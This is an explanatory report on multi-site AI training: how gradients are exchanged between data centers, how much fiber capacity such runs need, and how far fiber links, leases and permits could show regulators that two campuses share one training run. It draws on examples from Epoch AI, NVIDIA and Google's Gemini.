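# Fiber links between data centers as evidence of a shared AI training run

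## How one model is trained at several sites

Developers of the largest AI models sometimes train a single model at several data centers at once. The sites may be a few kilometers or a few thousand kilometers apart, and optical fiber connects them so that their computers can exchange results during training. An inter-site link is a network connection of any length between two data-center sites.

A government that wanted to regulate the training of powerful models would have to know who has enough computing power for it. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, some people worry that split training would make this much harder to track. An official might know that a company has two large campuses 800 kilometers apart, but not whether it is training one model across both or doing separate work at each. The fiber between them is a sensible place to look,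 since two sites that never exchange data cannot be training the same model.

Companies split training runs across sites because single sites run short of power and land. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projects that the largest clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the biggest power plant in the United States can deliver. Meta wrote in *10X Backbone* (2025) that its clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) had outgrown its existing campuses, even counting the undeveloped land beside them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained in more than one data center, and that the distances between those data centers are not public.

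### What the sites exchange

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, a long list of numbers with trillions of entries in the largest models. At each step, the computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text, and calculate what small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. This list of corrections is called the gradient, and it has one entry for each parameter. The computers apply the corrections and start on the next batch. A very large run repeats this cycle many times, about 1.8 million in Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt run.

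Now divide each batch between two campuses. Each campus holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, an arrangement that engineers call data parallelism. If the first site processes n₁ examples and gets the gradient g₁, and the second processes n₂ examples and gets g₂, then the gradient for the whole batch is

g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

which is what one site would have computed from all the text by itself. Neither campus can find g alone. If each applied only its own corrections, the two copies would differ after the first step and drift further apart with every later one, and the company would end up with two models, each of which had learned from half the data. So the sites exchange gradients, average them and apply the same correction to both copies, which therefore stay identical. The shares need not be equal. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in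 *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, give the example of one campus with 100,000 GPUs and another with 75,000. The smaller one takes about three quarters as much text per step, and its gradient counts for less in the average.

Engineers also divide the work inside each copy of the model, for instance by spreading its layers, or single calculations, over many chips. Those chips have to exchange data almost constantly, so they usually sit close together. On the cluster in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a message between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as a message within one rack, so the engineers keep each copy inside one building and put different copies in different buildings. NVIDIA applies the same idea over longer distances, in three stages. The chips at each site first combine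 their gradients, the sites then exchange the combined gradients, and each site sends the result back to its own chips. The amount of data that crosses the link between sites at each step therefore depends mainly on the size of the model. Doubling the chips at both sites would hardly change it, although the steps might come faster.

### Waiting for the other site

In synchronous training, all sites combine their gradients at every step before continuing, so data crosses the link in huge bursts and every site waits for the slowest one. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that every leading model up to then, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had been trained synchronously. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally combines its results with the others', so the copies drift apart a little in between. According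 to Kryś and colleagues, such methods often cut synchronization by as much as a factor of 500, which could make training possible over ordinary internet connections, but they are unsure whether models trained this way can match the best ones. Schedules in between are also possible. Patel and colleagues expected developers to synchronize often within a campus, less often within a region, and least often across continents.

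Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so each kilometer of fiber adds about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) of delay. For campuses 1,000 kilometers apart, the delay is 5 milliseconds one way and 10 milliseconds round trip. Adding fibers between the campuses shortens the time it takes to send a gradient but doesn't reduce this delay.

The delay between distant sites can have little effect on training speed. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half of them in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, double that of a straight cable, presumably because cables follow roads and railways and the equipment along the way adds delay. The split run reached over 96 percent of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site. NVIDIA kept the slowdown small by cutting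 the gradient exchange into pieces and sending them while the GPUs were busy computing.

A simulation from the fiber maker Corning gives a much worse result. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 kilometers of ordinary fiber made the training of a 175-billion-parameter model take about 26 times as long on 8,192 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and about four times as long on the older and slower A100. Most of the gap probably comes from the assumptions. The simulated sites exchange their corrections layer by layer, so the travel time recurs many times within a step. The simulated chips also compute at their theoretical peak, whereas the real ones in NVIDIA's test ran at about half of theirs, which left more time for data to arrive. Both companies have a commercial interest, NVIDIA in the training software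 and Corning in the fiber. The real run deserves more weight, though it was small by current standards, and it means that a distance of 1,000 kilometers between two campuses does not rule out synchronous training. Short distances are still easier, and Meta looks for new sites within a limited radius of its existing ones because delay between chips slows its clusters down.

### Strands, wavelengths and miles

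A strand is a single glass optical fiber, about as thin as a hair. Links normally use strands in fiber pairs, with one strand for each direction of traffic. Equipment at the ends can send many colors of light, or wavelengths, down one strand at the same time. Each wavelength carries its own data stream, for example at 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gbps). Meta puts 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbps on a pair, which makes 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps). Typical systems in 2024 aimed for 20 to 60 Tbps, according to Patel and colleagues.

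Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity between two regions of a large AI cluster at 16 to 48 petabits per second (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). At 51.2 Tbps per pair, that capacity requires about 310 to 940 fiber pairs. For buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other, Meta uses simpler equipment that does not combine colors of light in one fiber, so it needs 64 times as many fibers.

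A modest cable holds 144 strands of fiber, and builders of long routes may want thousands. Underground cables often run through conduit, or buried pipe, and an owner may leave some of it empty for later. Light fades as it travels, so long land routes need amplifiers, which operators house in huts beside the cable. Todd Chapman, a fiber-industry veteran, puts the huts 80 to 100 kilometers apart (quoted in Miller 2025, *The Podcast Goes Dark! (Dark Fiber, That is)*). Meta's newest links can run up to 150 kilometers without such huts. For longer AI links, Meta's engineers expect the amplifier sites to be quite large, because there are so many fiber pairs to amplify, and to need their own planning permits and construction time. A new long route for AI traffic therefore needs a series of buildings along it, which are easier to spot than a cable.

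A route mile is a mile of cable path, while a fiber mile is a mile of one strand, so one mile of 144-strand cable contains 144 fiber miles. Companies tend to announce fiber miles, the larger number, which is a poor guide to cable length unless the strand count is also given. For example, 144,000 fiber miles could be 1,000 miles of 144-strand cable, enough to cross several states, or 83 miles of 1,728-strand cable, which would fit around one metropolitan area.

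### Four ways to get a link

A company can build the link itself, which the large cloud companies prefer, according to Patel and colleagues. Meta reports that connecting its AI sites takes new construction in most cases. Digging a trench involves permit offices, the owners of the land or road, and contractors, who all necessarily learn where the cable runs but not what it carries. The size of the cable doesn't show how much capacity the company needs now, because builders install far more fiber than they can use. They do this because most of the cost is in permits and digging. The same analysts estimate that 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than 200.

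Dark fiber is installed fiber that a customer leases without transmission equipment. The customer connects its own equipment and alone controls the traffic, according to a report by the consultancy CTC (2021) for California's utilities regulator. The report names Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the companies that lease dark fiber between their data centers. Customers usually lease through an indefeasible right of use (IRU), paying a large sum up front for 10 to 30 years. ICN's *Dark Fiber* advertises 20-year IRUs on the Illinois state network, and monthly leases with a minimum term of three years. The fiber's owner knows who the customer is, where the fiber starts and ends, and how many strands the customer leased. It mostly knows little else, because it maintains only the fiber and the customer monitors everything that runs over it, according to the vendor page VAST Networks' *Dark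 Fiber vs Lit Fiber*. The public may learn nothing, because carriers commonly keep their prices under nondisclosure agreements. There is also no good inventory of the supply. An article in Communications of the ACM, with figures from 2011, described much of the installed fiber as unlit, with no clear idea of how much.

The third way is to buy wavelengths. The carrier owns the fiber and the equipment, and the customer pays a monthly charge for a channel with a fixed data rate. This is faster to arrange than dark fiber, but the carrier learns more, because it knows the customer, both endpoints and the data rate, and monitors the path from end to end. In 2021 CTC described offers of 10 to 400 Gbps per wavelength. Meta's lower figure of 16 petabits per second would take 20,000 wavelengths even at 800 Gbps each, so buying wavelengths suits much smaller needs.

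Finally, a company can send its traffic over a shared backbone, a carrier's long-distance network that carries many customers' data on the same fibers. The carrier's routers have to read the address on every packet to forward it, so the carrier can keep flow records, which log who sent how much data to whom and when, but not the content. The drawback for the company is speed. *GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a research system tested on 64 chips at three data centers, reports that shared links between data centers have limited bandwidth and that the slow connections slow the whole training run.

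| Way to get a link | What is new on the ground | Who necessarily learns of it | What they know about the traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build it | Trench and cable, huts on long routes | Permit offices, landowners, contractors | Nothing |
| Lease dark fiber | Often only a short stretch to each site | The fiber's owner | Next to nothing |
| Buy wavelengths | Often only a short stretch to each site | The carrier | Endpoints and data rate |
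| Use a shared backbone | Often nothing | The carrier | Who, how much and when, if it keeps flow records |

Outsiders know least about the traffic on the fiber links that are easiest to see from the road. Permit files identify a company that digs its own trench, but if it also runs its own equipment, there is no carrier to ask about the traffic. Identifying a customer on a shared backbone requires a carrier that is willing or obliged to open its logs.

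### Five questions

The official with two campuses on a map has five things to find out:

1. Does a link exist?
2. Is its capacity large enough?
3. Who uses it?
4. Does it carry training traffic?
5. Do the sites work on one run?

A permit or lease can establish that fiber connects the campuses, but not how much capacity it has. Operators often light a few wavelengths at first and, as demand grows, add more by changing equipment at the ends, which nobody on the route would notice. The strand count gives only an upper limit on capacity. How much capacity is enough also depends on the training method, so a low-capacity link is evidence against synchronous training but not much evidence for or against low-communication training.

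Even if a fiber link has enough capacity for a shared training run, the cable may belong to a carrier with dozens of customers, none of whom owns either campus. Or the campuses may belong to a cloud company that rents its computers to others, so the traffic could belong to the company or any of its customers.

Even when it is clear that one AI company uses the whole link, the company has ordinary reasons besides training to want a high-capacity one. The oldest is copying customer data. A company that stores people's email, documents and videos keeps copies in distant data centers so that a fire or power failure at one site doesn't destroy the data. Meta has run a separate backbone for traffic between its data centers since about 2015, well before today's language models. The other reason is serving finished models to users. If any of several sites may answer a request, the company has to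 copy each new model to all of them and send requests and stored conversations between them.

A link's size helps to tell these cases apart, at least when the link is very large. In 2025 Meta said that a single pair of sites on its new AI network had twice the capacity of the entire global backbone it had built over the previous ten years. Backups or chat requests seem unlikely to suddenly need that much, so a link of this size between two campuses full of AI chips probably serves training. A link of a few dozen terabits per second could serve any of these purposes.

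Training traffic between two sites does not prove that they are working on one run. Converge Digest's *Microsoft Details Network Silicon and Data Center Architecture* reports that Microsoft's AI sites can switch among pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text), later fine-tuning, and producing synthetic text for other models to learn from. One campus could produce synthetic text while the other trains on it, and whether that counts as one run is partly a question of definition. Two campuses could also train separate models and exchange only datasets and copies of finished models.

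Sometimes the company announces the purpose. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's new sites as directly connected in a dedicated network meant for training new models, though according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the Atlanta site also connects to older supercomputers and to the rest of the company's cloud. If Microsoft's description is accurate, it answers the fourth question for the network as a whole. Answering the fifth would require knowing which sites held copies of the same model at the same time.

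## Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt run

The capacity a link needs for a shared training run depends on the size of the model, how often the sites exchange gradients, and how long each exchange may take. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calculated the capacity needed for a run much larger than any at the time.

In Epoch AI's hypothetical design, a company that can't get ten gigawatts in one place builds 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare because it runs mostly when demand peaks. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most spare capacity, generates about 2 percent of the electricity it could produce in a year.

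Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to take part, and it thinks companies will build single campuses of several gigawatts before they try anything like this. It meant the design as a stress test, so it assumed that the whole cluster does only pre-training, although much of the computing would probably go to work that is easier to divide between sites, such as producing synthetic text.

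### The length of a step

Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, or 3.7 million GPUs. Working for 100 days at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations. That is 100 times as many as went into xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest run until then. It is unclear what model a company would train with so much computing power. Epoch AI chose one with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model whose training details it knew, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 2 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

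The sites exchange gradients once per batch, so larger batches mean fewer exchanges. A larger batch also gives a more accurate gradient, but the gradient hardly improves beyond what researchers call the critical batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps, which allows 4.8 seconds per step in a 100-day run.

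Epoch AI then allowed the gradient exchange to lengthen training by at most 5 percent, even if every chip sat idle during the exchange. With each training step rounded up to five seconds, that limit is 250 milliseconds per step.

### From parameters to fiber pairs

In Epoch AI's design, the sites split the gradient into 23 parts, one per site. A running total for each part travels around the ring, and each site adds its own numbers before passing it on. The sites then pass each completed total around until every site has a copy. The totals travel both ways around the ring at the same time, so the whole exchange takes one trip around the network. Each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, which is no more than it would carry with two sites.

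The time for one exchange is

t = (P × b) / B + L

where P is the number of parameters, b the number of bits for each correction, B the capacity of each link in each direction, and L the time that light needs to travel the ring. Epoch AI uses 16 bits per correction, so 72 trillion parameters make about 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) sends that in 0.19 seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which brings the total to about 0.22 seconds. The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond between them.

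The formula also gives the smallest link that meets the target: B = (P × b) / (t − L). With t at 0.25 seconds, that comes to 5.1 Pbps, so Epoch AI's design has some spare bandwidth. It would need this margin if the cables took an indirect route. Doubling the delay, as the real route between Chicago and Ashburn did, would lengthen the exchange to 0.24 seconds, just inside the limit. By comparison, an office internet connection of 10 Gbps with a delay of 100 milliseconds could send the gradient of a model with only 560 million parameters in one second.

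Epoch AI assumes the same 51.2 Tbps per fiber pair as Meta, so six petabits per second takes about 120 pairs. It compares that capacity with MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries up to 200 Tbps, one-thirtieth as much. The link is less unusual than this comparison suggests. According to Patel and colleagues, undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 fiber pairs because each extra pair adds to the cost, while companies digging up routes on land in metropolitan areas tend to lay hundreds or thousands. The 120 pairs are 240 strands, which would fit in one 288-strand cable.

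Even the smallest of the 23 data centers could supply the links it needs. It would have about 1,530 racks, with network ports totaling 44 Pbps, and would have to supply a 6 Pbps link to each of its two neighbors.

### What the fiber would cost

Epoch AI estimates that burying fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer and that the fiber and its casing cost about $6,700 per kilometer, for a total of roughly $290 million over 4,800 kilometers. Each of the 23 sites also needs about 240 switches at about $20,000 each, which adds $120 million. The combined $410 million is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI expects the data centers to cost, and the racks inside them would cost another $150 billion.

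The $410 million estimate is too low because it leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the ring. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. Epoch AI also leaves out amplifiers, which it thinks would add at most $4.8 million. Patel and colleagues put amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers, or at 50 to 80 sites along the ring. Even with 50 sites, $4.8 million would be less than $1,000 per fiber pair at each site, which seems far too little for the equipment, let alone the buildings.

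Still, $4 billion would be under 2 percent of the $240 billion for buildings and racks, so the expense wouldn't keep a company that could afford the cluster from building it. Permits might slow the company down, since Epoch AI expects the paperwork for digging across state lines to be complex.

### How far the answer can move

The batch size is the least certain input. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Epoch AI uses for comparison, was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens, about one-seventeenth of Epoch AI's figure. With batches that small, the ten-gigawatt run would need nearly 32 million steps of about 0.27 seconds each. Five percent of a step would be about 14 milliseconds, less than the 24 milliseconds that light takes to travel the ring, so no amount of fiber could meet the target. Epoch AI uses a larger batch because the critical batch size seems to grow roughly with the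 square root of the amount of training text, but its figure is a long extrapolation.

The type of model also strongly affects how much data the sites exchange. Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here about 4 trillion of 72 trillion. The amount of computing depends on the 4 trillion parameters each token uses, while the amount of data exchanged depends on all 72 trillion. A model with 4 trillion parameters that used all of them for every token could keep the same chips busy, and the sites would exchange one-eighteenth as much data at each step.

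Patel and colleagues counted 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, which doubles the traffic. They considered models of 100 trillion parameters or more, and thought 5 Pbps between campuses in one region and 1 Pbps between regions were reasonable guesses for what companies would build. At 1 Pbps, Epoch AI's exchange would take nearly 1.2 seconds, about a quarter of the step.

The assumption that the chips wait during the exchange affects the result more than any of this. Epoch AI calls that assumption pessimistic, because the sites can start sending some corrections while they are still calculating others. If the exchange could take up the whole step, 1.15 petabits would have 4.8 seconds to cross each link. That would require 240 Tbps, one twenty-fifth of 6 Pbps, which five fiber pairs could carry. If the exchange took up half of the step, each link would need 480 Tbps, or ten pairs.

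For a model of 2 trillion parameters, the size of Behemoth, each exchange is 32 terabits. Sending that in 0.25 seconds takes 128 Tbps, or three fiber pairs. Sending it over five seconds takes 6.4 Tbps, or eight wavelengths of 800 Gbps on a pair that can hold 64.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a training run like the one for Meta's Llama, a smaller model that has already been trained, combines its gradients about every 6.2 seconds. Its figures imply that each exchange moves 812 gigabytes, or 6.5 terabits. Spread over the step, that is about 1 Tbps, or two wavelengths. If the link were so small that the exchange took 60 seconds, and the chips waited for it, training would take about ten times as long.

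### Corrections that arrive late

The exchange can overlap with computing in two ways, which affect the model differently. One is to send each part of the gradient as soon as it is ready. The chips calculate the gradient backward through the model's layers, so they can send the last layer's part while they work on the others. Every site still applies the complete gradient before it starts the next batch, so the result is the same as without overlap. But only part of the exchange can overlap with computing this way, because some of the gradient isn't ready until the end of the step.

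To use the whole step, the sites have to start the next batch before the last batch's corrections have arrived. They then apply each gradient to a model that has already changed since they calculated it. Engineers call this gradient staleness. (A method in *LACCO* (2026) avoids it, but for low-communication training.)

How much staleness hurts training depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into changes to the parameters. In *ACCO*, Nabli, Fournier and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny 36-million-parameter model with AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models. Applying gradients one step late damaged training badly. When they trained for twice as long, the delayed model came close to the normal one but did not quite match it.

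They avoided the damage by splitting each batch in two. The sites use the first half to estimate the next version of the model, then calculate with that estimate while they finish the real update. On a 125-million-parameter model, this gave results close to those of ordinary training in about 25 percent less time. However, the method needs two exchanges per batch instead of one, which would double the bandwidth needed on Epoch AI's ring from 240 Tbps to about 480 Tbps.

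Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, found a simpler solution, which is to change the optimizer. They trained models with and without a one-step delay and compared the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a 360-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, the delay raised the loss from 2.612 to 2.890, which means the model gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average. With Muon, a newer optimizer that several developers have adopted for large runs, the delay raised the loss by only 0.012, lowering that probability by about 1 percent.

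When a late gradient arrives, the optimizer can work out which update it should have made one step earlier and add the difference between that update and the one it made as a correction. In the largest experiment, which used a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.906 without delay, 1.911 with delay, and 1.906 with delay and correction.

Zmushko and colleagues delayed the gradients to keep chips busy when different chips hold different layers of a model, not to link distant sites. The rule for updating the model is the same in both cases, so their finding probably carries over, though perhaps not to every size of model. Epoch AI's model is 7,200 times as large as theirs. They also found that a batch larger than the optimum can make the penalty for delay large, and Epoch AI's batch is already at the estimated limit of what is useful. On this evidence, a company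 that spread the exchange over the whole step would lose little quality on a medium-sized model, but might learn the effect on a huge one only by training it.

### The test between Chicago and Ashburn

The run that NVIDIA split between Chicago and Ashburn in 2025 tests part of this theory. The chips reached 51 percent of their theoretical speed when training at one site and 49 percent when training across two, a slowdown of less than 4 percent, within Epoch AI's 5 percent target.

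NVIDIA doesn't give the capacity of the link, but one can estimate how much capacity the run needed. The model has 340 billion parameters, so a gradient with 16 bits per parameter is 5.4 terabits. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), one phase of the model's original training used 1,536 GPUs, the number NVIDIA later used at each site, and took 10.3 seconds per step. If the exchange is spread over the whole step, it needs about 0.5 Tbps in each direction, which fits on one 800 Gbps wavelength. If it must finish in 5 percent of the step, it needs about 11 Tbps, or 14 wavelengths on a single fiber pair.

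Each GPU sends very little data between sites. In the original training, each copy of the model took up 96 GPUs, so 1,536 GPUs held 16 copies. If the test used the same layout, the 16 copies at one site first combined their gradients, and each GPU then had to send the other site only one-sixteenth of the gradients for its slice of the model. This is presumably what NVIDIA means when it says each GPU needs roughly 1/N as much bandwidth between sites as within a site. It comes to 3.5 gigabits per GPU per step, or about 0.34 Gbps over ten seconds, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a 400 Gbps network port. A shorter step could double this rate, and so could using 32 bits per gradient value.

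NVIDIA's communication software also spreads traffic over many machines. In an example from NVIDIA's *NCCL Deep Dive*, four GPUs in one machine, each with a 400 Gbps port, would put 1.6 Tbps on a single connection between sites. Sending the four streams through different machines lowers that to 400 Gbps per connection, although the total on the fiber stays the same. The software can also use TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, between sites, even if the chips within each site use a specialized network.

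The links seem to have been real. NVIDIA names the two sites, both Oracle cloud data centers, and mentions no emulation. An engineer emulating the distance in a lab would more likely have set a round trip of around 10 milliseconds than the 21 that NVIDIA measured. It is unclear whether the run had its own fiber or shared it with Oracle's other customers. Either is possible by the estimate above.

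The post also lists 375 machines of eight GPUs each, which makes 3,000 GPUs rather than 3,072, and it reports the run's speed but not the model's quality. The test is good evidence for Epoch AI's design on delay but weak evidence on capacity. Epoch AI's design has 23 sites instead of two, a model more than 200 times as large, and a step about half as long. Even with the exchange spread over the whole step, its links would have to carry about 450 times as much traffic.

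Other real links fall between the two. *GeoPipe* describes data centers connected at 3.2 Tbps over 120 kilometers, which by the formula would suit a one-trillion-parameter model with the exchange spread over five seconds. The paper considers dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers impractical, but Epoch AI's cost estimates suggest they are practical for a company with billions to spend. It also notes that long links lose more data than links inside a building. Epoch AI expects lost data to require about one retransmission per exchange, adding about a millisecond, but that assumes good equipment and a network with no other traffic.

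Scott Guthrie of Microsoft said in 2025 that the company's AI WAN, which connects its AI data centers, supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, as quoted in *multicluster training*. He didn't say whether that was the capacity of one link or of the whole network. If it was one link, it could carry the data exchange in Epoch AI's design spread over the whole training step, but sending the data in a burst would need 15 times as much capacity.

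### Build or lease

| Model | Time for each exchange | Capacity each way | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 trillion parameters | 0.22 seconds | 6 Pbps | About 120 fiber pairs |
| 72 trillion | 4.8 seconds | 240 Tbps | 5 fiber pairs |
| 2 trillion | 0.25 seconds | 128 Tbps | 3 fiber pairs |
| 2 trillion | 5 seconds | 6.4 Tbps | 8 wavelengths |
| 340 billion | 0.5 seconds | 11 Tbps | 14 wavelengths |
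| 340 billion | 10 seconds | 0.5 Tbps | 1 wavelength |

Of these links, only the first would almost certainly need new construction. Its 120 pairs would not fit in a 144-strand cable, which holds 72. A company might find that many for lease in a large city, since most American metropolitan areas still have plenty of unused fiber, according to Patel and colleagues. It would be very unlikely to find them on all 23 links of a ring between gas plants, so it would have to dig along much of the route and put up amplifier buildings large enough for 120 pairs.

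A company that needs only three to five pairs could lease them wherever an owner has that much to spare on every stretch of the route, and might dig only the last few kilometers to each site. Five pairs are ten strands, about 7 percent of a 144-strand cable. The needs in the bottom three rows are small enough that a carrier could meet them with wavelengths on fiber it already runs. For a model of a few trillion parameters, the absence of new trenches between two campuses is therefore weak evidence that the company isn't training it at both, even if the sites combine their gradients at every step.

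But these are minimums, and a company with a ten-gigawatt cluster would have good reasons to build far more. If its chips wait 5 percent of the time, $12 billion worth of buildings and hardware is in effect idle, which is several times the cost of the fiber and transceivers. Meta already plans about three to eight times Epoch AI's figure between the regions of its Prometheus cluster, which suggests that it wants to use those links for more than averaging gradients once per step.

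## Google's Gemini training

Google has trained large models across several sites since at least 2023, though nobody has built Epoch AI's ring of data centers. Google used a network that it first built for search, video and cloud services. Almost everything outsiders know about this training comes from Google, which has not said where it took place.

### Gemini Ultra

Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes how Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips in several data centers. TPUs (tensor processing units) are AI processors that Google designs itself. Google had trained its previous flagship, PaLM 2, in a single facility, according to the trade publication DCD (Data Center Dynamics).

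Google groups TPUv4 chips into SuperPods of 4,096. Fast dedicated links connect the chips in a SuperPod, and an optical switch can rearrange those links in about ten seconds. For Gemini Ultra, engineers split the model across the chips within each SuperPod and gave each SuperPod different text to process. The SuperPods therefore had to exchange little besides gradients, some of which traveled between data centers.

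Google wrote that its network's latency and bandwidth were sufficient for synchronous training, but it published neither figure. Its software scheduled data exchanges to overlap with computation as much as possible. Outsiders can't work out how much capacity the links needed, because the calculation requires the number of parameters and the length of a training step. Google gave parameter counts for its two smallest Gemini models, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, but not for Ultra.

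Gradients may not have been the only traffic between sites. When hardware failed, the system restored the model from an intact copy in the memory of other chips instead of reading a saved copy from storage. Google credits this method with raising the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85 to 97 percent. The report doesn't specify where the copies were. If the intact copy was at another site, each recovery would have sent the model's full state across the link. Lockwood, an engineer whose notes compare how companies train at several sites, understands Google to mean that one SuperPod held several copies, in which case the recovery traffic would have stayed inside the building.

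The SuperPods that trained Gemini were probably on more than one campus. The term "data center" doesn't settle this, because it can mean a single building and Google's large campuses have several. But Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that Google had trained the model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", and that the company doesn't disclose how many locations it used. He said that using several sites provides resilience if one has a power problem, and gives Google the room and electricity for a larger cluster. DCD expected outsiders to learn more about the possible distances between sites once Google offered the same technique to its cloud customers.

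DCD also noticed that, after releasing the report, Google removed cosmic rays from the list of causes of hardware failures. The change is trivial, but it shows that a company can withdraw a technical detail after publishing it. Google kept the passage on several data centers.

### Later models

According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google also trained these models synchronously on several pods of 8,960 newer chips "distributed across multiple datacenters", with different text for each pod. The report doesn't give sites, distances or link capacities, and no remark like Kurian's rules out that the data centers were neighboring buildings on one campus.

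The newer software could also continue the run when part of the cluster failed, which happened several times an hour. With the older method, the chips might have waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines. Now training resumed with fewer chips after tens of seconds and ran at about 97 percent of full speed until the failed group came back. This helps explain Kurian's point about resilience, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with a method in which every site waits for the slowest. The set of chips working on a run can therefore change from hour to hour. In principle a whole site could drop out and rejoin, though Google doesn't mention a case.

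Google reported that the chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing and attributed the rest to failures and to regrouping after them. It didn't mention time spent waiting for other data centers, either because data exchanges between them overlapped with computing or because Google counted the exchanges as computing.

Less is public about later Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the training hardware and software in two short paragraphs. Google says it used TPUs, which it can group into large pods, and two software systems, JAX and ML Pathways. The card does not mention data centers or the network between them. Pathways let a single program direct the whole Gemini Ultra run, but Google could also use it inside one building, so its use does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro was trained across several data centers.

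*Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes the 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship of October 2026. According to this summary, the card's training entry is again TPUs, JAX and Pathways. Google's 217-page companion document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers safeguards and risk assessments.

The missing detail is weak evidence that Google went back to training at one site, because model cards are shorter than technical reports and companies have little reason to describe their infrastructure in them. The newer runs also may not have been synchronous, since Google's researchers have developed a low-communication method, Decoupled DiLoCo.

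### Campuses in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio

In 2024, Patel and colleagues looked for places where Google could share a training run between data centers, and identified two regions where its largest AI campuses are close together.

One region is on the border between Iowa and Nebraska. Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles (24 kilometers) from each other, and a fourth site at Lincoln is about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away. The analysts estimated that Council Bluffs and Papillion together had more than 500 megawatts of capacity in 2023, much of it for TPUs. They expected the four sites to form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026, and Lincoln to eventually become Google's largest individual site. The other region is around Columbus, Ohio, where they expected three campuses to reach a combined gigawatt by the end of 2025.

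These distances do not prevent synchronous training. Light crosses 24 kilometers of fiber in about 0.12 milliseconds and 80 kilometers in 0.4 milliseconds, while training steps last seconds in most of the large runs with published figures. The two regions are roughly 1,100 kilometers apart, and Patel and colleagues thought that Google could connect them to train one model with several gigawatts of power. This is plausible, because NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn covered almost the same distance and lost less than 4 percent of its speed. But Patel and colleagues offered no evidence that Google had done it.

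The evidence behind the rest of the account varies a good deal:

| What Patel and colleagues wrote | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers | Google's own statement |
| Google is expanding the Council Bluffs campus | Pictures from the analysts' own database |
| The western part of Council Bluffs has close to 300 megawatts, and Papillion more than 250 | The analysts' estimates, with no method |
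| One building at Council Bluffs holds a vast number of TPUs | The analysts' belief, which they label as such |
| Google is upgrading its sites in the region with high-bandwidth fiber | No source |
| The four sites will form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026 | A forecast |

The pictures were evidently taken from above, since the text refers to "the building at the bottom" and to an eastern expansion. A satellite or aerial image can show buildings, cooling equipment and construction work, but not which chips are inside or fiber that is already underground. The fiber claim matters most here but is the hardest to check, because the analysts also cite no permits for these campuses, and a permit would be the natural source for a fiber upgrade.

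SemiAnalysis sells the database behind these pictures, the Datacenter Model, which covers more than 5,000 data centers with quarterly power figures and forecasts. Its customers pay for accuracy, so the firm has a reason to get the sites right. It also has a reason to make its free articles sound well informed, and readers who haven't paid can't see how it arrived at the numbers. The article makes at least one error, placing Papillion, a suburb of Omaha, Nebraska, in Iowa. The error doesn't affect the distances, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely against a map.

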